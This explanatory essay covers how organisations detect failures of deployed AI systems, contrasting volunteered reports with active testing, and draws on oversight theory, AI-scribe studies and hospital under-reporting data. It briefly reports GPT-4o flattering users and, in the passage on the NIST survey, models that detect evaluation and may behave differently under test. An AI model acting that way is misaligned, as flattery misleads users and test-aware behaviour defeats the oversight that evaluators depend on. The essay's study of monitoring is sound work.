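# User and staff reports versus active testing for monitoring deployed AI systems

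## Two ways to find out how a deployed AI system fails

An AI system is deployed once people rely on it for real work, such as answering a shop's customers or drafting a doctor's notes. Developers test such systems before release, but they can't foresee everything users will ask, and a generative model (one that composes text or images) may handle the same question well one day and badly the next. Some failures therefore appear only in use, and whoever is responsible for the system needs a way to find out about them.

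An organisation can find out how a deployed AI system fails in broadly two ways. Users and staff can report the failures they come across, or the organisation can actively test for them. Testing takes much more effort than waiting for reports, so an organisation whose users report failures reliably may want to test less. How much testing it could drop depends mostly on the failures that nobody reports.

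A *report* is a statement by a user, a staff member or an outsider that the system did something wrong in a particular case. For example, a shop's chatbot might tell a customer that they have fourteen days to return goods when the shop's policy gives them thirty. The customer makes a report by looking up the policy and writing to complain. A service desk employee who tells the technical team about the mistake also makes a report, as does a journalist who publishes a screenshot of it. These are *volunteered* reports, because the reporter acts unprompted. If the shop picks out a reply and asks the customer whether it was correct, the answer is a *solicited* report.

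In *active evaluation*, or active testing, the evaluator chooses what to examine. The shop could send test inputs, using a script that asks the chatbot fifty questions about returns every night and compares the answers with the policy. It could use *random review*, in which a supervisor reads two hundred randomly chosen real conversations each week. Or it could run an automated classifier, a second program that scans all the day's conversations and flags any in which the chatbot gives a return period other than thirty days. The classifier checks far more conversations than the supervisor, but it detects only the kind of error its makers thought of, and it makes errors of its own.

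User complaints can expose a failure quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of users complaining that it flattered them. The public record of AI failures also comes largely from people outside the organisation that runs the system. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), an analysis of 480 AI incidents, attributes only 24 of them (5.0%) to internal monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings brought the other 456 to light. These figures don't show how many failures reports find relative to testing. If a nightly test catches a wrong answer and an engineer fixes it quickly, the episode probably never enters a public database, and some of the outside researchers may well have found their incidents by testing.

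### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists had already studied the same choice in government oversight. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the United States Congress oversees the agencies that carry out its laws. In *police patrol* oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. In *fire alarm* oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agencies, then waits to hear from them. Those means include access to information and the standing to challenge an agency's decision in court, according to Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*.

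They argued that a legislator who wants to be re-elected will rationally prefer the alarm. A legislator on patrol spends much of the time examining agency conduct that bothers no voter. An alarm directs the legislator to the cases that constituents care about, where stepping in can earn credit, and citizens and interest groups put in most of the time and money that watching takes. A Congress that holds few hearings may therefore still be supervising its agencies. In their account of the argument in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) point out that alarms also have a deterrent effect, because an agency that expects someone to raise the alarm has a reason to stay in line beforehand.

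The efficiency argument carries over easily to AI. If the shop takes the place of Congress, the chatbot that of the agency and the customers that of the citizens, waiting for complaints again looks like the efficient choice. But the argument assumes that people who are harmed will complain. Hall and Miler (2008) read McCubbins and Schwartz as holding that disaffected interests "will invariably sound" the alarm, which requires that those interests can tell the agency has harmed them and that they then speak up. A trade association with lawyers on its staff may well meet both conditions, but a customer who asks one question, gets a confident wrong answer and throws away the receipt meets neither.

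Cameron and Gordon define a fire alarm as a notice of bad performance that is readily perceived, reliable and nearly free to the person in charge. They list ways that sentinels, their term for the people who raise alarms, can fall short of this definition, including bias. In a model of public services by the economist Prendergast, clients complain when an official refuses them a benefit and keep quiet when he grants one, whether or not the decision was right. Students do the same with grades. Chicago Booth's article *From 2005* (2005) gives the example of a guilty suspect, who has no reason to point out that the police failed to arrest him.

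The shop has this problem. A customer is pleased and says nothing if the chatbot wrongly tells her that she has sixty days to return a coat, but another may complain even when it correctly tells him that his thirty-day return period is over. Complaints will therefore under-represent the errors that cost the shop money, and some will be about correct answers. A manager who relied on complaints alone would think the chatbot was too strict and might make it more lenient.

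Sentinels can also raise the alarm too often. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, whose work Cameron and Gordon summarise, modelled appeal judges whose dissents alert the Supreme Court to a questionable ruling. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Court starts to ignore the dissents. In Cameron and Gordon's own model, which deals with elections, voters must be able to check an alarm with almost no effort, or they will often dismiss it as fake. The shop can check a complaint more easily than a voter can check an alarm, at least if it keeps transcripts and can tell from the complaint which conversation it concerns.

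McCubbins returned to the subject ten years later. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) uses models to derive the conditions under which legislators cope with agencies that know more than they do, which earlier writers had assumed. Delegation produces better government under some conditions and amounts to abdication under others. The later theory therefore does not justify always waiting for an alarm, because whether an alarm system works depends on the particular people and institutions involved.

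Some evidence from outside AI suggests that complaints can be informative. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how third parties might audit AI systems, cites an analysis of nursing homes, where harm is hard for an outsider to see. Complaints that the authorities had investigated predicted how the homes did at later inspections, though investigated complaints are presumably better evidence than unscreened ones. The paper also warns about bias in who complains. It cites findings of bias in recent complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of consumer lending, and notes that the bureau's early complaints, if anything, came disproportionately from minority neighbourhoods. The mix of people who complain can apparently change over time, even within one institution's complaints system.

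### From failures to reports

A little notation makes it easier to see where the alarm can fail. For a given period and a given kind of failure, let

- *N*, the exposure, be the number of uses of the system;
- *p*, the failure rate, be the share of uses in which the system fails;
- *d*, the noticing rate, be the share of failures that some possible reporter recognises as failures;
- *q*, the willingness to report, be the share of noticed failures that someone then reports;
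- *f* be the rate of false reports, that is, reports of a failure that did not occur, per sound use.

Then

expected true reports = *N* × *p* × *d* × *q*

expected false reports = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f*

The first line counts the failures that people report. Out of *N* uses, *N* × *p* go wrong, people notice a share *d* of those, and they report a share *q* of what they notice. The product *d* × *q* is the *report sensitivity*, *s*, which is the share of all failures that lead to a report. The second line applies the false-report rate to the uses in which nothing went wrong. Both lines hold by definition, provided that each use produces at most one report, so someone has to merge duplicates first. In these terms, McCubbins and Schwartz assume that *d* and *q* are both close to 1.

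Suppose the shop's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations in a month and forty complaints come in. The table shows four situations in which we would expect forty complaints.

| Failure rate (*p*) | Failures in the month | Noticing rate (*d*) | Willingness to report (*q*) | False reports per sound use (*f*) | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 80% | 50% | 0 | 40 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 40% | 10% | 0 | 40 |
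| 10% | 10,000 | 4% | 10% | 0 | 40 |
| 0% | 0 | – | – | 1 in 2,500 | 40 |

A chatbot that never errs and one that errs in every tenth conversation lead to the same customer reports. The second and third rows differ only in the failure rate and in the share of errors that customers spot, which is 40% in one and 4% in the other. Such a gap in spotting errors is believable, because customers notice at once when a chatbot answers in the wrong language, but a wrong answer of "fourteen days" sounds like an ordinary returns policy.

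Checking the forty complaints against the transcripts would reveal the false complaints in the last row, but it would not help distinguish the other three rows, where every complaint is true. Forty confirmed reports would show that at least forty conversations went wrong, so the failure rate for the month was at least 0.04%. To calculate the rate itself, the shop would have to divide the number of confirmed reports by *N* × *s*, and it cannot learn *s* from the inbox.

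Random review is another way to estimate the failure rate. If the supervisor reads 1,000 conversations drawn at random and recognises every failure in them, she should expect to find about one failure in the first situation, ten in the second and a hundred in the third. She doesn't need to know what customers notice or how readily they complain, but she must be able to recognise wrong answers, and someone has to pay for her time.

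How much it matters that *s* is unknown depends on what the reports are for. Congress needs only one credible alarm to open an inquiry into an agency, and the shop needs only one good complaint to discover that its chatbot has the returns policy wrong. A low *s* is tolerable for these purposes, as long as failures are common enough that somebody eventually reports one. But the shop needs an estimate of *p* to decide whether the error is rare enough to accept, or whether last week's fix worked, and forty complaints alone are almost useless for estimating it.

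### Monitoring practice in 2026

A shop that wanted to set all this up properly would find little settled guidance. Rao, Keller and colleagues surveyed the field for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. NIST published their survey, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops with practitioners, held in April and May 2025. They concluded that, overall, best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still at an early stage.

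They sort monitoring into six categories according to what it measures:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operations: whether its infrastructure delivers consistent service;
- human factors: the quality and transparency of its dealings with people;
- security: its exposure to attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and policies;
- large-scale impacts: its wide downstream effects on people.

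Reports probably cover these categories very unevenly. Users notice an outage and many wrong answers, but they are poorly placed to notice that an attacker has extracted data or that the system has broken a rule they have never heard of. Large-scale impacts may be impossible in principle for users to notice, because the harm can be "potentially unobservable at the individual level", a phrase the survey takes from Paeth and colleagues. In such cases *d* is zero, and even willing users will not report the harm.

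Rao and colleagues found no standard guidance for reporting incidents or responding to them, and each public incident database applies its own criteria. Workshop participants remarked that what counts as an incident depends heavily on news coverage, that organisations have little incentive to report their own incidents, and that it was unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security hole. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite Dai and colleagues, who have proposed aggregated individual reporting, a scheme that would pool users' reports and search them for patterns. Dai and colleagues point out that users may stay silent because reporting is too burdensome or because they do not know that they can report. Both of these lower *q*. If only unhappy people answer a survey, some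 of them may be complaining about correct answers that they disliked.

Active testing does little better in the survey. To mark an output as a failure, an evaluator needs something to compare it with, and the correct answers for real traffic are often late, expensive or unavailable. The shop's written returns policy provides a comparison, but a system that gives open-ended advice has no equivalent. Human reviewers struggle to keep up as usage grows, and Rao and colleagues consider it an open question how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate. They also cite findings that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them (*evaluation awareness*), so these models may behave differently under test than in use.

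Most of this is testimony. The workshop quotations come from notes, and the literature search stopped in June 2025, so the survey is good evidence of what practitioners found difficult at that time but weaker evidence of how common each difficulty is. The survey is also qualitative, so it doesn't estimate *d* or *q* for any system. A remark that people ignore pop-up surveys gives the shop reason to expect a low response, but the shop still can't tell whether its forty complaints represent a hundred failures or ten thousand.

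## From a failure to a noticed failure

The shop's customers notice some of the chatbot's mistakes far more easily than others. The noticing rate *d* therefore varies by kind of failure, and for some kinds it is zero, however attentive people are.

### What makes a failure visible

To recognise a failure, a person has to see the output or its effects, have something to compare them with, and regard the difference as a failure rather than as normal. The table sorts failures by how hard they are to recognise, from those almost every user notices to those no individual can notice.

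| Kind of failure | Example | What a person needs in order to notice it | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious from the output | A chatbot replies in the wrong language | Only the reply | Almost every user |
| Contradicts what the user knows | A medical note lists a disease that the patient doesn't have | Knowledge of the case and a careful reading | Users who check |
| Contradicts a source the user hasn't seen | A chatbot gives the wrong returns period | The written policy | The few who look it up |
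| Does visible harm only later | A scan analysis misses heart disease | A later illness or test, and a link back to the output | Some people, after the harm |
| Affects someone who doesn't see the output | A medical note leaves out a worry that the patient mentioned | Access to the note | The patient, if she ever reads it |
| Exists only as a pattern | A lender's model refuses one group more often than another with the same finances | Results for many cases | No individual |

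Whether a failure is noticed depends largely on what the person who sees the output already knows. Customers ask about returns because they don't know the policy, so they are unlikely to spot a wrong answer. An employee who knows the policy well would spot it immediately. A failure counts towards *d* as noticed if any possible reporter recognises it, so one knowledgeable person who sees the replies can raise *d* considerably. Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements, even for an expert, because nothing on the screen prompts doubt.

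Some failures are noticed only because they cause harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose heart analysis came back negative in January 2019. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the earlier result was a false negative. The manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than to its software, but a software error could have surfaced in the same way. If the patient had stayed well, perhaps nobody would have found the mistake. A delay before the harm appears also gives people time to forget the output or blame something else.

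The person at risk may also never see the output. An AI scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The doctor checks the draft, but an error in it mainly endangers the patient. According to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), a University of Edinburgh review of 27 articles found that such notes leave out the patient's own narrative, values and concerns. The patient could judge that omission better than the doctor, but may never read the note. The review is weak evidence of how often notes have such omissions, because its analysis of risks relies largely on editorials and opinion pieces.

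A biased loan model shows why *d* can be zero. Suppose the model assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups with identical finances, and refuses 400 in the first group and 550 in the second. If it had treated both groups like the first, 150 more people in the second group would have got a loan. All 550 receive the same letter, and none can tell whether they are among the 150. A loan officer who handles a dozen of the files can't tell either. Anyone who compares the two groups' refusal rates will see the gap.

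Babic and colleagues give a medical example of the same difficulty. If a device gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of having a disease, it has not necessarily malfunctioned, because about 20% of patients given that estimate should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, its probabilities are badly wrong, or *miscalibrated*. Someone can discover this only by comparing predictions with outcomes across the whole group, since a report about one patient is almost no evidence of miscalibration.

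### What doctors report about AI scribes

Doctors should be good at noticing scribe errors, since they were in the room. Two Californian hospital systems have published evidence on what their doctors report, one from comments doctors volunteered and the other from assessments it asked them for.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) typed into a scribe app between June 2024 and October 2025. Physicians commented on 467 of 50,123 consultations, or 0.93%. Of the 470 physicians in the data, 55 wrote all the comments, and one of them wrote 151, nearly a third of the total.

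The comments included praise as well as complaints. One group of 22 praised the scribe for getting the "s" right in restless legs syndrome, and another 15 consisted of the single word "comprehensive". Dai and colleagues set aside 77 comments that were not about safety and used software to group the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about medication errors such as misspelt drug names and wrong doses. The next largest, with 67, was about sleep medicine, including missing symptoms and missing phone numbers for sleep centres.

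The sleep group appears to reflect one specialist who commented a great deal, but a manager who saw only these counts might conclude that the scribe performs especially badly in sleep medicine. When Dai and colleagues kept at most ten comments from each physician, which affected five people, a sleep group still appeared. The comments are good evidence that the scribe made these errors, but the size of each group depends heavily on how often each physician comments.

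The 415 silent physicians are harder to interpret. Some may have had no errors to report. Others may have corrected errors without reporting them, as Dai and colleagues warn, and some physicians in a separate survey described extensive editing as a burden. These errors are noticed failures that nobody reported, so they lower *q* but don't affect *d*. Still others may have signed notes without reading them closely and missed the errors. Medical Economics quotes Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, as saying that a doctor who has seen 49 perfect notes won't be fully attentive to the fiftieth. UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it.

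The University of California, Davis asked physicians to look for errors in notes drafted by an AI scribe. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes the pilot, in which 31 physicians used the scribe to create 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The organisers asked each physician to assess ten draft notes on each of two days. Physicians used a short form to report whether the scribe had included something by accident, left something out, made something up or shown bias, and how dangerous each error would be if nobody corrected it. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in.

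The physicians assessed 356 notes and found at least one error in 114 of them, about a third. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, hallucinations (statements the scribe made up) in 11.5%, and accidental inclusions, such as a remark attributed to the wrong person, in 9.3%. They rated an error as potentially serious in 19 notes (5.3%), one of which wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

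These figures have their own problems. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and most assessed fewer notes than the organisers had requested, despite reminders. They judged their own patients' notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and nobody compared the notes with a recording. A physician who had forgotten a remark could not notice that the scribe had left it out, so the true error rate may be higher. On the other hand, the form counted as an omission anything the physician would personally have included, so some omissions may have been trivial.

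Dividing the San Francisco comment rate by the Davis error rate gives a poor estimate of doctors' report sensitivity. The 390 San Francisco comments on safety amount to 0.78% of consultations. Dividing this by the share of Davis notes with any error gives about 2%, while dividing it by the share with a potentially serious error gives about 15%. But the two studies cover different hospitals, physicians and periods, and they count different things. A San Francisco comment might concern a missing phone number, which the Davis form may or may not have treated as an error, and one comment might describe several errors.

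Even so, 31 physicians at Davis produced 356 assessments in two months, whereas 470 at San Francisco produced 467 comments in sixteen months. When asked about particular notes, the Davis physicians found errors in many of them, so the scarcity of comments at San Francisco is weak evidence that the notes there were accurate. The form probably raised *d* as well as *q*, because physicians could see from it what to look for. They also used it to record the 242 notes in which they found nothing wrong. Volunteered comments rarely cover such notes, which are needed to calculate an error rate.

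Inviting users to comment in general may achieve much less than asking them about a chosen note. The separate San Francisco survey went to users of every scribe the hospital system offered, and Dai and colleagues analysed answers from 279 physicians. Only 50 of those physicians used the app that the comment study covered, which is about the number of people who had commented unprompted.

### How much hospital reporting systems miss

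Hospitals provide better measurements of report sensitivity because researchers can compare staff reports with the same patients' records. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary medical care, not AI.

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues examined 795 randomly chosen records of adults admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004. They looked for adverse events, meaning physical injuries that medical care had caused or contributed to. Trained reviewers searched each record for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote, and investigated wherever they found one. Physicians then checked the findings. For comparison, the researchers ran an automated search of discharge codes and counted the events in each hospital's voluntary reporting system.

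The three methods together detected 393 adverse events. Record review found 354, discharge codes 35 and voluntary reports 4, which would put *s* at about 1%. These counts add up exactly to the total, so the researchers may have credited each event to only one method, and staff may also have reported some of the 354. At one of the hospitals, a separate team examined all the available information about each patient, which allows a comparison that doesn't depend on how the events were credited. Record review identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an adverse event according to that team, and voluntary reporting identified none.

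None of the four reports concerned any of the eight events that ended in death. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so general neglect of safety is unlikely to explain the gap in reporting. The study's definition probably explains some of the gap, because it included injuries that nobody could have prevented, which staff may not have regarded as failures. The study also has a conflict of interest. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the record-review method, partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute.

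Later reviews give similarly low figures. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, who concluded that voluntary reporting finds about 4% of the adverse events that a trigger-based search finds. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* gives a range of 2% to 8% for voluntary reporting.

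*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), also examined why reports were missing. It started from harm that reviewers had already identified among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured an estimated 14% of these events. Administrators said that staff had not perceived another 61% as reportable. Staff commonly reported events like the remaining 25% but had not reported these.

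These shares allow a rough split of report sensitivity into noticing and willingness. If nobody recognised the 61% as failures, then *d* was 39%. Staff reported 14 of every 39 events that they did recognise, so *q* was about 36%:

*s* = *d* × *q* ≈ 0.39 × 0.36 ≈ 0.14

On these figures, 61% of the harm would have gone unreported even if staff had reported everything they recognised. The split is only approximate. Staff may have recognised that a patient had been harmed but thought the rules did not require a report, in which case *d* was higher and *q* lower. The administrators were also explaining after the fact why other people had not reported.

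HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals missed about half of these events. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* presents the fall from 86% to 49% as an improvement in reporting, but the newer study also counts events that hospitals found by means other than reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events, and inspectors could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. Record review had flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring had flagged 40%. Much of the apparent progress may therefore come from active checking, or simply from the newer study including events found that way.

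The newer study also gives reasons for the misses. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications or side effects. According to TechTarget, staff could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying illness, and 4% happened after the patient went home. An AI scribe's error could go unnoticed for similar reasons, for example if a doctor assumes that all drafts need some tidying or if the harm appears after the visit.

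Under-reporting of drug side effects is also well documented. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews studies that compared spontaneous reports with the reactions found by more intensive data collection. *Why are there deadly drugs?* summarises the review's result as a median under-reporting rate of 94% across 37 studies from 12 countries, which corresponds to an *s* of 6%.

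Even drug reactions that are almost impossible to overlook can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which large areas of skin detach. Doctors almost certainly noticed the condition, though some may not have linked it to a drug, so much of the loss was probably in *q*. An Australian study at a single centre found reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Reporting rates varied so widely for similarly visible reactions that a value of *s* from one reporting system is not a reliable estimate for another, let alone for a chatbot.

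Health professionals who don't report drug reactions may say they didn't notice any. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives* describes a survey in which 55 respondents had never reported a drug reaction. Of these, 43 (78%) said they would have reported one if they had recognised it. However, a survey like this can't measure *d*, because people can't count the reactions they failed to notice.

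### Reports on AI medical devices

There is less evidence about AI products. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA keeps these reports, along with voluntary ones, in a public database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues identified 823 AI devices and 943 associated reports from 2010 to 2023.

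A blood glucose monitor and a laboratory system that identifies microbes account for 594 of the reports, or 63%, by Babic and colleagues' breakdown. (They also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, which is hard to reconcile with the breakdown, where the four most-reported product types make up 82%.) The typical complaints were wrong glucose readings and misidentified microbes. These failures may be easier to notice than a miscalibrated risk score, because a patient can take a second reading and a laboratory can repeat a test. But Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers may instead be unusually diligent about reporting. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so *N* is unknown and nobody can compare failure rates.

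Babic and colleagues also point out that a useless device may go unreported. In their hypothetical example, emergency department doctors find a triage tool unhelpful and ignore it. They know it works badly, but they don't think of this as a malfunction, and nobody has much reason to file a report.

Pooling reports might still reveal some patterns if the reports contained enough detail. For example, an AI device may work well at one hospital and badly at another whose patients differ from those in its training data. But all 943 reports lack the location of the event, and 73% don't record whether the reporter was a health professional. Some labels are also misleading. Two reports are labeled as deaths, although in one the family said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved.

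Recalls offer a partial check on what the reports miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and a collection of manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 devices, but 22 of these were recalled, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. In an older cohort, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of devices were recalled, but only 5.2% had reported adverse events.

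The reports and notices that did exist were informative. Eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both of Ren and colleagues' sources had a recall, compared with 2.7% of those that appeared in neither. Users may have noticed problems even in the 22 cases where a recall had no public warning, because some complaints to manufacturers may not have reached either source and a search by device name can miss relevant records. Manufacturers may also have found some of the faults in their own tests.

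## Why people who notice a failure report it or stay silent

Someone who notices a failure still has to decide whether to report it, and the willingness to report, *q*, is the result of many such decisions. In a simple model, a person reports if

(value of a fix × belief that the report will matter) + reward > effort + expected retaliation

The value of a fix is what the reporter gains if the organisation corrects the failure, including any satisfaction at sparing other people from it. The belief is the reporter's estimate of how much the report will raise the chance of a fix. Expected retaliation is the chance that the reporter will be punished multiplied by the harm the punishment would do to them.

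Suppose a customer finds that a shop's chatbot gave her the wrong returns period. A fix is worth £2 to her, and she thinks a complaint has a 10% chance of producing one, so complaining is worth 20p. Writing an email would take five minutes, which she values at £1, so she stays silent. If the shop put a complaint button under every reply, complaining might take only 5p worth of her time, and she would do it even though she cares no more about the failure. She would also write the email if it might get her a refund on a £60 coat. Complaints will therefore over-represent errors that cause losses customers can recover.

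Whether people believe a report will achieve anything depends on what they know about earlier reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that give people very different grounds for that belief. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank, which must respond, so people who complain can expect an answer about their own case. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla collected data from volunteers on YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. YouTube commented publicly on the results but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm, so the volunteers couldn't tell whether taking part had achieved anything.

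People who report a failure can be rewarded with attention as well as money. Users who complained about the GPT-4o update in April 2025 could turn its flattery into funny or shocking posts, which Dai and colleagues suggest helped the complaints spread. A flaw that affects few people and makes a dull post offers no such reward, even if it is serious.

Employees have different reasons to stay silent. A doctor who corrects an AI scribe's draft has already protected that patient, so a report would help only later patients. This may help explain why most of the San Francisco physicians never commented. Employees also have more to fear from retaliation than most customers do. A service desk worker who reports a chatbot's error may annoy the manager who chose it, or may have to admit that he passed on a wrong answer.

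A company with a legal duty to report failures can usually fix a fault without telling anyone. It therefore gains little from reporting beyond what it gains from the fix, and it may face a fine, a lawsuit and bad publicity. Its main reason to report is to avoid a worse penalty for staying silent.

### When one report is enough

When several people notice the same fault, each may leave it to the others to report it. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analyses this situation as a game and connects it with "diffusion of responsibility", Darley and Latané's explanation of why bystanders fail to act.

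Suppose *n* people notice a fault and one report is enough to get it fixed. Everyone gains *v* from the fix, but each person who reports loses *c*, which is smaller than *v*. A person does better by reporting if everyone else is certain to stay silent, but by staying silent if someone else is certain to report. When all *n* people behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to report with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between reporting and staying silent.

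Let *z* be the probability that any one person stays silent. A person who reports gets *v* − *c* for certain. A person who stays silent gets *v*, unless all the other *n* − 1 people stay silent too. Setting these equal gives

*v* − *c* = *v* × (1 − *z*^(*n*−1))

and therefore *z* = (*c*/*v*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The probability that nobody reports is *z* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(nobody reports) = (*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

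The table shows the results when the burden of reporting (*c*) is a fifth of the value of the fix (*v*). A person who knows that nobody else has noticed always reports, because *c* is smaller than *v*.

| People who noticed (*n*) | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody reports | Expected number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 1.6 |
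| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 1.6 |

The chance that nobody reports rises with the size of the group, as *Let George Do It* also notes, but it never exceeds *c*/*v*, which is 20% here. The expected number of reports, shown in the last column, may matter more to the shop. It is about the same whether two people or a hundred noticed the fault, so the number of complaints would be a very poor guide to how many customers the fault had affected.

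The effect on *q* depends on whether people notice the same failure or separate ones. If ten employees read the same wrong reply, that is one failure, and *q* is 83%. If ten customers receive the same wrong answer in separate conversations, those are ten failures, and *q* is 16%. The shop has an 83% chance of hearing about the fault in both cases.

These figures rest on the strong assumptions that everyone knows how many others have noticed, stands to gain and lose the same amounts, and decides without seeing what the others do. Experiments have not generally confirmed the prediction that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. One possible reason is that people differ, so a large group is more likely to include someone like the San Francisco physician who wrote 151 comments, for whom reporting seems to have been easy or worthwhile whatever anyone else did.

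The model also assumes that the shop acts on the first report. Dai and colleagues' pooling scheme would require more, because one bad experience doesn't necessarily indicate a problem with the system. If the shop waits for twenty complaints, the first achieves nothing alone, and everyone may stay silent even though all would benefit from a fix. Publishing early complaints could then encourage other people to add theirs, whereas if one complaint is enough, publishing it gives others a reason to stay silent.

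The burden of reporting may also fall as more people come forward. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models this case and finds that larger groups can be more likely to succeed if the burden of volunteering is small enough. The risk of retaliation plausibly falls in this way, since an employer can punish one critic more easily than twenty.

An organisation can avoid much of the problem among its staff by making one person responsible for reporting chatbot faults. The others can then tell that person what they have seen, which takes less effort than a formal report. It can't do the same with its customers, who usually don't know one another and don't work for it.

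### Errors that suit the user

Some people stay silent about a failure because they gain from it, like clients who are wrongly granted a benefit by an official. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) assumes that these clients know they aren't entitled to the benefit, but that the official's superior can find out only by paying for an investigation.

In the reporting model, a fix has negative value to a customer who benefits from the error, so neither a complaint button nor a promise of anonymity would persuade him to report it. Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 1,000 return requests, wrongly refusing 30 and wrongly accepting 70. Even if all 30 customers who were wrongly refused complain, the shop hears about only 30 of the 100 errors.

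Prendergast focused more on how complaints affect the official. If a complaint is likely to lead to an investigation, the official can protect herself by giving clients what they want. When this temptation is strong, her superior does best to investigate fewer complaints, even though they identify real errors, and to check more of the cases in which nobody complained. Under some further assumptions about costs, the superior investigates more cases overall but corrects fewer mistakes.

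Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* describes Prendergast's follow-up study of the Los Angeles police. In 1998 the department began investigating every complaint, instead of 50% to 70% of them, and it also made complaining easier. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999, while narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. Prendergast argues that arrests fell because officers avoided confronting suspects in order to stay out of trouble.

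The timing fits this explanation, but a comparison over time in one city can't rule out other causes. The increase in complaints also doesn't show that policing became worse, since people may have found it easier to complain. A shop that adds a complaint button should likewise expect more complaints about its chatbot, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

Prendergast's argument applies most strongly where the system's purpose isn't to please the user, as with software that assesses benefit claims or marks essays. It also relies on the simplifying assumption that investigations always discover the truth, so clients never complain about correct decisions. Real customers do complain about correct decisions, which gives the people who run a chatbot still more reason to make it generous if complaint numbers affect their pay. The shop can counter this by including in its random review plenty of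 conversations where the customer got what he wanted.

### Paying for reports

An organisation can try to raise *q* by offering a reward. Software companies already run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find security flaws. For AI, Dai and colleagues list the similar option of paying for reports that turn out to describe a real problem.

Paying for reports also attracts false ones. Suppose the shop's chatbot fails in 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, and customers notice 400 of these failures and report 40. A bounty that raised *q* from 10% to 50% would bring in 200 true reports. But if it also led customers to complain about one in 200 of the 99,000 sound conversations, the shop would receive 495 false reports, which would make up 71% of the 695 it had to check.

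Paying only for confirmed reports helps discourage false ones if the checks are good. Suppose the bounty is £20 and making up a complaint takes 20p worth of effort. Making up complaints is profitable on average if more than 1% of them get past the checks. The shop could ban people who submit false complaints, but that would also discourage honest customers from reporting when they aren't sure whether the chatbot was wrong.

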